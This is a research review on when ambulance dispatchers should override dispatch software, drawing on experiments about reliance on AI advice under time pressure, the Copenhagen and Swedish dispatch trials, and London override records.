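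*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method that groups cases an algorithm cannot tell apart and tests whether experts can. Algorithms often did better than people on average, but human judgment improved predictions for particular cases that the researchers could identify in advance.

An ambulance service could apply the same test to second vehicles. Dispatchers would record any unease before the crew arrived, and the service would compare incidents that had the same data in the software and for which it proposed one ambulance. If crews needed backup more often when the dispatcher was uneasy, the unease would be evidence for sending a second vehicle. If a second crew is already there, though, the service can't tell whether the first would have asked for one. During the trial it would therefore have to either not act on the unease or judge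 the need for backup from what the first crew found.

People don't always use their extra information well. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports online experiments in which people predicted demand for products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't. This increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%. When the researchers encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, errors fell by 34%.

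*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it hasn't used, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this gives more accurate results when human estimates contain random error. If the software estimates a 9-minute drive and the dispatcher knows that a closed bridge adds 4 minutes, the best estimate is 13 minutes. A dispatcher who estimates the whole journey might also misjudge the ordinary traffic and say 17.

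New information can matter a lot when the event is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them is consulted and raises the alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both raise it, and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

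But two sources that rely on the same evidence don't add up in this way. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the machine's information that the person already has. A person who allows for this overlap correctly would never make worse decisions because of the advice, but one who treats the advice as independent can, if the overlap is more than half and the machine is weak.

With the settings that Amin and colleagues use for their graphs, if the overlap is 67%, such a person does best with the advice only when the machine's precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors) is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times the person's. Below that range, the person does better alone, and above it the machine does. If the overlap is 45%, the advice helps as long as the machine is no more than about 1.5 times as precise as the person. If the overlap is above 75%, either the person or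 the machine alone always does better than the person with the advice.

When deciding whether to send a second vehicle, the dispatcher should look for details that the software hasn't used. If a caller with chest pain mentions that her husband also feels faint, a second vehicle may be worthwhile, especially if the house has a gas heater.

### Coverage that the dispatcher may overlook

The main argument against overriding is that the software may be protecting coverage that a dispatcher focused on one patient overlooks. The dispatcher will see the time saved for that patient but may never connect a later patient's delay with the override. Many assignments under Jagtenberg and colleagues' coverage-based rule would have looked like mistakes to someone watching a single incident.

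This argument applies only if the software takes coverage into account. Software that follows the closest-idle rule has no such reason to propose a more distant ambulance. If it passes over one that appears nearer, the likely explanations are a wrong position, a wrong driving time, or an unavailable crew.

Even when the software protects coverage, that is a less plausible explanation for a distant ambulance if the patient is urgent. In *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors*, the optimised policy held back the nearest suitable ambulance from only about 5% to 9% of patients classed as high-risk, even in the fleets where it did this most. Suppose that 5% of proposals are wrong and that half of the wrong ones send a surprisingly distant ambulance. If 5% of the right proposals for urgent patients also send one, then q, the chance that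 such a proposal is wrong, is 34%. If 30% of the right proposals for less urgent patients do, q is only 8%.

Software may also propose a basic crew when an advanced crew is nearer, to keep the advanced crew available for another patient. The method in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* penalizes sending an advanced crew to a patient whom a basic crew could treat. A dispatcher who sends the nearer advanced crew instead may be undoing an intended trade-off.

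Before adding a second ambulance, the dispatcher should know whether the software evaluated sending two. If it did, its proposal of one may mean that the other ambulance is more useful where it is, and the dispatcher should have new information about the patient before sending it. But the method just described never assigns more than one ambulance to an emergency, so its proposal of one isn't evidence that a second would be wasteful. The dispatcher still has to consider how sending the second ambulance would reduce coverage elsewhere.

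A dispatcher with better information can still make worse decisions by giving too much weight to the patient on the phone. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models a manager who can act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to a better-informed agent with different aims. Delegating to the agent is best only if the manager would make the same choice after seeing the agent's information. Otherwise, keeping a human in the loop can make decisions worse. A dispatcher can apply this test by asking whether a colleague responsible for the whole area would agree to the override after hearing the reason.

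People may also override to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion (2024)* models workers who override an algorithm too often because following it makes them look unskilled. An ambulance service that praised dispatchers for bold overrides could have the same problem.

Experience may not correct these habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise a model from *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023). In it, a decision-maker learns how accurate a machine is only from cases where they choose to act, such as by taking a biopsy. Even a rational person may never learn the machine's true accuracy and may keep overruling it some of the time. Dispatchers have a similar difficulty because they can't observe how the ambulance they rejected would have done.

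### Proposals that allow for overrides

If dispatchers override some proposals, the software's designers may need to change what it proposes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this adherence-aware advice. In their model, a person follows the advice with a fixed probability, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they did before. The designer looks for the advice that gives the best results at that level.

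Advice that is best for someone who always follows it can harm someone who sometimes doesn't. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, the old way of working scores 0.5, while the new advice scores 0.55 if the person always follows it but only 0.275 if they follow it half the time. The person has to follow the advice more than 95% of the time for it to beat the old way, because it leads to a situation in which their usual next step is very bad.

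The same could happen with ambulances. Suppose the software proposes sending the only ambulance in the north because it plans to move another there immediately. The complete plan adds an expected 2 minutes of waiting for later patients, but sending the ambulance without replacing it adds 8. If the dispatcher's usual choice would add 3, the plan is better only if the dispatcher accepts the second move more than five times in six. Otherwise, the software should propose an assignment that doesn't depend on the second move.

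Following the advice only some of the time can also help. When Grand-Clément and Pauphilet changed the example so that the person's usual next step was better than the algorithm's, following the advice half the time scored 0.775, more than either policy alone. Mixing two policies can't outscore both if one of them is already the best possible.

When each decision has no effect on the next, the best advice doesn't depend on how often people follow it. Ambulance assignments do affect each other because they draw on the same fleet, so adherence can matter. The loss from assuming that people always follow the advice depends partly on what they do when they ignore it. In a simulation of machine maintenance, advice designed for perfect adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return if people never repaired the machine when they ignored the advice. If they still repaired it after a breakdown,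 the loss was at most about 0.5%, provided they followed the advice at least 35% of the time.

Whether software should propose a second ambulance depends partly on how often dispatchers stand the extra crew down early. In the earlier example with three incidents an hour, the threshold for sending one was 23% with early stand-down and 32% without it. If the patient has a 28% chance of needing the second ambulance, software should propose it only if dispatchers stand the extra crew down early at least about half the time.

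Designers can also learn from the proposals that people reject. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that Sun and colleagues, working with Alibaba's warehouses, changed the recommended box sizes for orders where workers were more likely than not to override the software. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

Assuming a single adherence level is a simplification, because a dispatcher may accept nearly every proposal at 3 a.m. and question many more at noon. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy (2026)* lets the person's response vary with both the recommendation and the circumstances. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) also let the machine withhold advice except at critical moments. In a control room, this would give dispatchers fewer proposals to assess.

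Another approach is to divide the cases between people and machines. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. For this to work in dispatch, the software's measure of confidence would have to reflect missing information. If nobody has entered a bridge closure, the software can calculate a precise arrival time for an ambulance that can't get across.

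## Experiments on machine advice under time pressure

A hurried dispatcher can over-rely on a machine's proposed assignment by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Experiments can measure both errors because researchers can plant wrong advice and control how long people have to respond. Most of these experiments use artificial tasks and volunteers with no dispatch experience, but two randomised trials took place in working control rooms.

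### Puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. For each alien, the screen showed its symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. When two medicines were correct, the better one addressed more of the symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a short reason for each recommendation.

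Some participants worked alone, some saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, and some had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. The rest got a random mixture of all three conditions. Two clocks on the screen created time pressure, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. Participants could keep working after the 60 seconds, but the second clock turned red.

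In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in every other block. The clocks had no significant effect on over-reliance, but people who had worked with them kept working fast after they disappeared, so the blocks without clocks were not a clean comparison. If dispatchers react the same way, some habits from a busy hour may carry over into the quiet hour that follows.

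For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave 316 new participants a single 20-minute block, with or without the clocks. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants' answers matched. The clocks raised this share from 41% to 59% when people saw the advice first. It also rose when people had to answer first, from 36% to 44%, but that change was too small to be sure of.

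A match doesn't prove that the participant followed the advice, since some would have made the same mistake alone. Matches also include cases where the recommended medicine was correct but not the best. Similarly, in dispatch, the proposed ambulance may be good enough even though another would have been slightly better, and a hurried dispatcher has good reason to accept it.

The extra over-reliance lowered scores surprisingly little. With advice first, the average score fell only from 77% to 74% under time pressure, while the time per puzzle dropped from 76 seconds to 41. People working alone sped up by about as much, but their average score fell from 66% to 51%. The advice raised the average score by 11 percentage points without time pressure and by 23 with it. A dispatcher who accepts more bad proposals when rushed may still make better decisions than one who ignores the software.

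Making people answer before they saw the machine's advice slowed them down without clearly improving their answers. Under time pressure, they took 55 seconds per puzzle and scored 76%, while people who saw the advice at once took 41 seconds and scored 74%. A control room that hid each proposal until the dispatcher had picked a vehicle would risk a similar delay on every incident.

Requiring an answer before showing the machine's advice might still be worthwhile for some people. Participants who relied too much on the advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. Under time pressure, having to answer first raised this group's score on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the people who over-relied, so a service would have to look at how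 each dispatcher had handled proposals that turned out to be wrong.

The participants who relied less on bad advice scored higher than both people working without the AI and the AI alone, which scored 70%. They did so even though the AI had access to all the information they needed, which was on the screen. The puzzles therefore can't test overrides based on information that the software lacks.

### Whether the advice or the judgment comes first

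Other experiments seem to disagree about whether hurried people use a machine's advice more or less. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference between two of them to when people saw the advice. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and people moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues asked people to decide before they saw the advice, and more time made them more willing to give up their own answer for the AI's. In both cases, hurried people stayed closer to the answer they had started with, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

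Time pressure could therefore cause over-reliance in one control room and under-reliance in another. If the proposed vehicle is already on the screen when the dispatcher opens the incident, hurry makes it harder to reject a bad proposal. But a SECAmb dispatcher may have been reading the notes for up to four minutes and have a vehicle in mind before looking at the suggestion. In that case, hurry makes the dispatcher more likely to ignore a good suggestion.

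The effect of time pressure on reliance also depends on which part of the work people have to rush. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that less time to study the problem had no consistent effect, while less time to reconsider an answer usually reduced reliance.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment that shortened only the time for studying the problem. The 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether they showed the same person. They then saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and had as long as they liked to give a final answer. Seeing the system's decision raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points after 2 seconds of viewing and 12 after 10 seconds. People also switched answers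 more often after the shorter viewing, in 17.7% of cases compared with 14.8%, partly because their first answers were worse and so they disagreed with the system more often.

The experiment was less informative about over-reliance. When the system was wrong, its decision cut people's accuracy by 44% after 2 seconds of viewing and by 31% after 10 seconds, but it made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference could easily be chance. Participants' confidence had a clearer effect. Those who had been guessing switched to the system's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong, while those who had felt sure switched about 7% of the time in both cases. Participants seem to have switched because they were unsure, with little ability to tell good advice from bad.

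| Experiment | When people saw the advice | What they had less time for | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | With the puzzle | The whole puzzle | More matches with flawed advice |
| Swaroop and colleagues | After a first answer | The whole puzzle | Slightly more matches, possibly by chance |
| Rastogi and colleagues | At the start | The whole task | Less movement away from wrong advice |
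| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | Reconsidering | Usually less use of advice |
| Hua and colleagues | After a first answer | Looking at the faces | More use of advice, no clear change in accepting errors |

Time pressure in these experiments mostly changed how much people used the advice, so its effect on their results depended on how good the advice was. Hurried people did not become better at telling right advice from wrong in any of the experiments.

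The effect can also be small. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical image assessment, 28 participants moved 48% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's without time pressure and 54% of the way with it. If someone's own estimate is 40 and the AI's is 60, time pressure would change their final answer from 49.6 to 50.8. Participants who were more confident in their own ability tended to rely on the AI less.

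### When the aid is no better than the person

Greater reliance improves decisions only if the machine is more accurate than the person would be alone. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested an aid that was no more accurate than the participants would have been alone. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a weapon.

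People detected the weapons better with 10 seconds than with 5. The aid made performance worse overall, because people could do about as well or better without it. Rieger and colleagues had thought it might at least help those in a hurry, since earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues had found that people follow automated advice more closely under extreme time pressure. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with medical X-rays in which a highly reliable aid did offset the harm from time pressure, although people using it searched the images less.

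A dispatch service could use the same comparison to decide what its staff should do when rushed. Suppose a hurried dispatcher picks the best vehicle 80% of the time. If the software does so 90% of the time, the dispatcher should lean towards its proposals. If a road closure across the city has reduced the software's rate to 70%, leaning towards its proposals leads to worse choices, but time pressure will probably make dispatchers do it anyway. A supervisor who knows about the closure can help by telling everyone before the next rush.

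Taking longer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who spent longer on a decision rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. Participants chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have caused either effect. They may have spent longer on cases where they already disagreed with the AI. The same experiment raised the stakes for some participants, who tended to defer to wrong advice more often, though this difference was uncertain.

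### Trauma doctors and late recommendations

Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment involved 35 surgeons, emergency and critical care doctors and other senior clinicians from six American hospital systems, all used to making urgent decisions. Each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real patients, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice took about a minute and a half to report the findings of the ambulance crew and then of the hospital examination. Participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after the report ended.

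The participants had no support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also recommended for or against each treatment once the report had ended. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong, and the participants knew only that the system sometimes made mistakes.

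Participants got about 55% of decisions right without support and between 64% and 68% with recommendations, depending on when they settled on an answer. After adjustment for differences such as specialty, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Participants took no longer to decide. The display without recommendations produced a smaller gain that could have been chance, but it wasn't clearly worse than the display with them, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the recommendations.

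The timing suggests that many of the recommendations had little effect. In about half of the decisions, participants had picked an answer after hearing the crew's report and the first vital signs, before any examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

Participants who saw the recommendation after choosing an answer rarely changed it. They corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers when the recommendation was correct, and abandoned 2 of 31 right answers when it was incorrect.

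Mastrianni and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and time. An early recommendation can influence the decision but relies on little information, while a later one is more likely to be right but may come after people have made up their minds. Dispatch software has the same problem. It can propose a vehicle as soon as it has an address, but it may take several more questions to establish that the patient is trapped or very heavy. By the time the software proposes a second vehicle, the dispatcher may regard the incident as settled. A revised proposal probably needs to be more conspicuous than the first and to show what has changed.

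Eighteen participants said they took the recommendations into account, and 12 said they ignored them. Some worried that departing from a recommendation could have legal consequences. A clear rule on overrides could reduce this worry.

All participants worked under the same time limit, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure changed how they used the advice. They also treated one patient at a time, so unlike a dispatcher, they never had to consider whether helping one patient would delay help for the next.

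### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021 that met their criteria. Only two were randomised trials. One tested machine advice in calls where every second matters, and the other tested it during ambulance shortages, when patients had often been waiting for more than half an hour.

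Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from what the caller and the call-taker had said so far. If the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the call-taker's screen. The call-takers, who were nurses and paramedics, were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed car immediately if they believed the alert.

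The software processed 169,049 calls and detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests among them, while the call-takers detected 77.5%. But it also raised false alarms in 2.6% of the other calls, compared with 0.4% for the call-takers. Because cardiac arrests were rare, only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. When the call-takers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

Blomberg and colleagues showed call-takers a random half of the software's alerts and hid the rest. Among the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software detected, call-takers recognised 93.1% when the alert was visible and 90.5% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took them an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups, about 20 seconds longer than the software. The alerts also did not clearly increase the share of callers who received instructions for chest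 compressions, which was 64.8% with visible alerts and 61.9% without.

The call-takers already recognised nine in ten of these arrests without help, so even perfect use of the alerts would have added only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Still, call-takers failed to recognise 22 arrests with an alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues think more training might have helped.

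The alerts also appeared more than a minute into the conversation, when call-takers may already have had another explanation for the symptoms. That would fit Cao and colleagues' finding that hurried people tend to keep their first answer, but the trial can't test this because it didn't vary time pressure.

Ignoring some of the alerts was more reasonable than it looks from the 22 missed arrests alone. If call-takers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but they would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who didn't need one. This would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. There would have been 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised, because when an alert appeared and the call-taker did not suspect an arrest, the patient was having one about 3.4% of the time.

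In the earlier example that gave an urgent patient's wait four times the usual weight, the thresholds for sending a second ambulance were 3% in a quiet area and 11% in a busy one. On those illustrative figures, obeying an alert the dispatcher doubts is barely worthwhile on a quiet night and not worthwhile on a busy evening. A cardiac arrest justifies a greater weight, so the true thresholds may be lower.

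Before sending two vehicles, call-takers can respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, which takes a few seconds and no ambulance. If the answer suggests a cardiac arrest, they can start the instructions for chest compressions and send both vehicles. The trial's protocol had call-takers go straight to a full response if they believed the alert, so the trial couldn't show whether alerts work better as a prompt to ask again.

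This experiment came closest to testing the decision to send two vehicles, but it measured whether call-takers recognised a cardiac arrest rather than which vehicles they sent. Its main comparison also excluded false alerts, so it couldn't show how often visible alerts led to unnecessary responses.

### Risk scores when ambulances are short

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish trial, which involved the people who assign ambulances in two control rooms. The control rooms serve about half a million people and have 32 ambulances at peak hours. The patients were adults whom nurses had classed as needing an ambulance but not lights and sirens. When an ambulance came free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare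 them.

The computer then randomly either displayed nothing or marked the patient with the highest risk score and showed whether its confidence was high or low. The score came from the patient's age and sex, the answers to the nurse's questions, the nurse's notes and similar data. In both cases, the dispatcher talked to the nurses before choosing who would get the ambulance.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst. They judged vital signs by the National Early Warning Score, which combines measurements such as pulse, breathing and temperature. Across 1,245 comparisons, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the risk score and 62.5% without it, so the risk score led to about one more correct choice in every 17 comparisons. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of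 the time.

Dispatchers followed the score in 80.9% of cases. Without seeing it, they would have picked the same patient about 54% of the time, so it changed many decisions. If they had always followed it, they would have been correct 72.2% of the time.

Dispatchers departed from the score in 19.1% of cases, which lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. In those cases, their choice must therefore have been correct about 20 percentage points less often than the score's. A dispatcher in this situation should have had a strong reason to disagree.

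But the trial excluded many of the strongest reasons for an override. Spangler and colleagues told dispatchers to leave out any comparison in which the patients' locations affected who should get the ambulance, or in which someone was outdoors and at risk of hypothermia or already had medical staff with them. The estimate therefore applies to disagreements about how sick a patient is. It is weak evidence about overrides based on a blocked road or on coverage.

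Vital signs are also an incomplete measure of need. A patient in severe pain who is alone at home may have normal readings, and a dispatcher who sends that patient the ambulance is counted as wrong. Patients who had to wait were measured later, and their condition could have changed by then.

Dispatchers made poor use of the confidence display. They followed the score 81.7% of the time when its confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low, even though the patient it marked had the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst, in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and only 67.4% of low-confidence ones. If the service had followed the score whenever confidence was high and let dispatchers decide the rest, it would have been correct 71.8% of the time. That is almost as often as if it had always followed the score, and dispatchers would still have decided about half of the cases. Agarwal and colleagues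 found a similar division of work best for fact-checking.

The score may also have saved time. The median delay between comparing the patients and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the score and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. If the saving is real, it matters most in a shortage, because the dispatcher could use those 106 seconds to look for a second ambulance or check on another waiting patient.

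The main result is fragile. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, which means no effect, to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues had planned for 1,500 comparisons but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Some vital signs were missing, and they warn that changing the random numbers used to fill the gaps can change whether the result is significant.

Some dispatchers may also have pressed the button again when no score appeared. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because nobody had sent an ambulance before the next comparison of the same patients, and 200 of those comparisons had begun without a score. Lee and colleagues rate this trial's overall risk of bias as high and express some concerns about the Copenhagen trial.

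Of all the trials, this came closest to a dispatcher's decision about which vehicle to send, but the decision was about which patient should get a single ambulance. Such shortages put less pressure on each decision than an emergency call does. Patients waited a median of 45 minutes before an ambulance was sent, and the control rooms usually kept one in reserve for life-threatening calls.

### Tests of software without a dispatcher

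Most of the other studies in the review compare software with people or past records, without giving the software's advice to working dispatchers. Lee and colleagues describe one by Shekhar and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to choose the most urgent of four ambulance requests. They gave it only the type of each request. Its choices agreed with paramedics' choices in 76.5% of scenarios, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous.

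The model therefore agreed with people most when the choice was easy, which is when a dispatcher least needs advice. When the paramedics disagreed, the experiment had no certain right answer to compare the model's choice with. Newer models might do better, but the experiment would still not show whether a dispatcher with several calls waiting could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

In another test without a human dispatcher, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DispatchMAS*, had one language model play the caller and another the dispatcher. Four physicians reviewed 100 simulated calls and judged that the artificial dispatcher had contacted the right additional services in 94% of them. The simulation could be useful for training, or for testing a set of questions before real callers hear them. It didn't include a fleet of ambulances to choose from.

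Even a clear gain in accuracy may not be an improvement for a particular service. Lee and colleagues report that software in Singapore sorted patients into three levels of urgency correctly 60.8% of the time, compared with 47.6% for call-centre staff. Per 1,000 patients, the software overestimated urgency in 146 fewer cases than staff did, but underestimated it in 14 more. A service that constantly runs out of ambulances might accept that trade-off, because each unnecessary urgent response can delay someone else, but a service with vehicles to spare would have little reason to.

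None of the 18 studies tests whether a dispatcher should send a second vehicle, and no other experiment appears to. A useful experiment would give dispatchers simulated incidents in which the software sometimes proposes too few vehicles and sometimes too many. It would vary the seconds available and the number of incidents waiting separately, because they can affect the decision in opposite ways. The simulation would also have to continue after each decision, so that an ambulance sent unnecessarily is unavailable when the next patient needs it. Otherwise, participants could get a perfect score by sending two vehicles to every incident.

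## What control-room records show about overrides

Control-room records differ from most of the experiments in covering real patients and experienced dispatchers, often across thousands of decisions. But nobody has marked the software's proposals as right or wrong, so the records show much more clearly when dispatchers override the software than whether they should.

### Manual choices in complex events

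*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analyses how dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns ambulances to medical emergencies. The more complex the event, the less they used it. They tended to choose ambulances by hand in difficult situations, even though services buy such software largely to help with them.

Dispatchers may have had good reason to rely less on the software in complex events. In a simple event, the best choice is usually the nearest suitable ambulance, which software can easily find. In a crash with several casualties and no clear address, the best choice may depend on facts the software lacks. But complex events are harder for dispatchers too. For example, the software might pick the best vehicle for 95% of simple events and 60% of complex ones, while the dispatcher does so for 90% and 50%. A dispatcher who stopped using the software in complex events because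 it made many more mistakes there would pick the best vehicle less often.

Comparing the outcomes of the two sets of assignments wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a service has 800 simple incidents and 200 complex ones. Ambulances arrive late at 5% of the simple incidents and 20% of the complex ones, whoever chooses the vehicle. Dispatchers accept the software's assignment for 90% of the simple incidents and 40% of the complex ones. Ambulances would then arrive late at 6.5% of the incidents assigned by the software and 14% of those assigned by dispatchers, even though the choice between them had no effect on lateness.

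| Who chose (illustrative figures) | Simple incidents | Complex incidents | Late arrivals | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 720 | 80 | 52 | 6.5% |
| Dispatcher | 80 | 120 | 28 | 14% |

The dispatchers' assignments are late more than twice as often, even though it makes no difference who chooses. If the dispatchers were better at complex incidents, and only 15% of their arrivals at those incidents were late, 11% of all their arrivals would still be late. A manager who compared only the totals would tell them to stop overriding the machine, even though their overrides helped.

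Dispatchers tend to leave easier incidents to the software, so the incidents where they override it can have worse outcomes even if overriding helps. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. Doctors give a strong drug to the sickest patients, so the patients who take it do worse than the others even if it helps them. Comparing complex incidents only with each other reduces the problem, but dispatchers probably leave the easier complex incidents to the software as well.

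Selection can also make overrides look better than they are. If dispatchers override only when a crew has just told them about a closed road, nearly all their overrides will be good. That doesn't mean they should override twice as often, because they would have weaker reasons for the additional overrides.

The finding also concerns the complexity of an event, which is different from the number of incidents. A motorway crash is complex even on a quiet night, while ten simple falls in an hour can occupy every ambulance in a small fleet. Dispatchers who choose ambulances manually for the crash may well keep using the software for the falls.

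Even counting overrides is difficult. In control rooms in the Dutch provinces of Brabant and Zeeland, the dispatcher clicks to request a proposal and gets a list of vehicles in order of arrival time, according to *Informatie over proces inzetvoorstel (IV) en voorwaard scheppend (VWS)*. A dispatcher who already knows which ambulance to send and doesn't request a proposal has not overridden one, and may have picked the same ambulance that the software would have listed first.

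In eastern Brabant, an override can look like an acceptance in the data. A dispatcher who doesn't want the proposed ambulance should remove it from the list and then alert the crew that the revised proposal puts first. The final assignment then matches the software's latest proposal, so the override is visible only if the log records the removal. The control room adopted this method after several incidents in which dispatchers linked an ambulance to a call but no pager message went out. The message is sent automatically only when the dispatcher works through the proposal, so a manual override could delay help to the patient even if the dispatcher chose the right ambulance.

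### Upgraded priorities in London

Some records let us check whether an override was right, because the crew later examined the patient. Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007) used a year of data from the London Ambulance Service to compare priority overrides with what paramedics found at the scene. The service used the Medical Priority Dispatch System, in which call-takers ask scripted questions to reach a recommended code. These overrides changed the incident's priority, not which ambulance went.

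The study covered three code levels, CHARLIE, DELTA and ECHO, in rising order of urgency. The researchers compared incidents that staff had upgraded from CHARLIE to DELTA with those left at CHARLIE, and incidents upgraded from DELTA to ECHO with those left at DELTA. If staff could spot patients whom the protocol had coded too low, the upgraded patients should have been sicker than the others. The researchers measured this in two ways, by whether the patient was in cardiac arrest and by whether paramedics took the patient to hospital as an emergency ("blued in").

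| Upgrade | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARLIE to DELTA | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 41.14 |
| CHARLIE to DELTA | Emergency transport | 0.89 | 0.34 to 2.33 |
| DELTA to ECHO | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 70.05 |
| DELTA to ECHO | Emergency transport | 1.17 | 0 to 7.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common among upgraded patients. None of the four results differed significantly from 1. Clawson and colleagues concluded that the study contradicts the belief that staff can accurately tell when a patient needs more than the protocol indicates.

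The cardiac arrest figures are too weak to support that conclusion. An odds ratio of zero means that no upgraded patient was in cardiac arrest, but the upper limit of 41 implies that only about 0.1 arrests would be expected among the upgrades to DELTA if those patients had the same risk as the rest. Even at five times the risk, the year's data would probably have contained no arrests among them.

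The transport figures are more informative. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the unhurried dispatcher doubted 60% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones, an odds ratio of 13.5. The hurried dispatcher doubted 40% and 20%, an odds ratio of 2.7. If staff upgraded whenever they had a doubt, and emergency transport correctly identified the patients whose code was too low, then the upper limit of 2.33 for upgrades to DELTA rules out both dispatchers' levels of skill, and the limit of 7.12 for upgrades to ECHO rules out only the unhurried dispatcher's. London's staff were therefore probably not very good at picking out the CHARLIE patients who would need emergency transport.

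But whether a patient was transported as an emergency is a doubtful test of whether an upgrade was right. Four of the five London authors later made a similar point in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025), a letter defending the protocol against the charge that it gives too many patients a high priority. They argue that many of paramedics' decisions about treatment and transport do not depend on the need determined at dispatch. Patients can sound at risk on the phone but be stable when a trained responder examines them. If that justifies the protocol's high priorities, it also justifies some upgrades for patients who were not then transported as emergencies.

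The measure also counts against overrides that prevented harm. Suppose paramedics take 10% of the patients left at CHARLIE to hospital as emergencies. Among upgraded patients the figure would have been 20% without the upgrade, but the ambulance comes sooner and early treatment stabilises half of that 20%. The records then show 10% for both groups, so staff appear to have no skill, even though they picked patients at twice the usual risk and helped many of them. A few minutes would rarely make that much difference, so prevention is unlikely to explain the whole London result.

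Other good overrides have little to do with how sick the patient is. A very heavy patient with a broken ankle on the third floor may need two crews and then be driven to hospital slowly, without a siren. Neither of the London measures would show that the second crew was useful.

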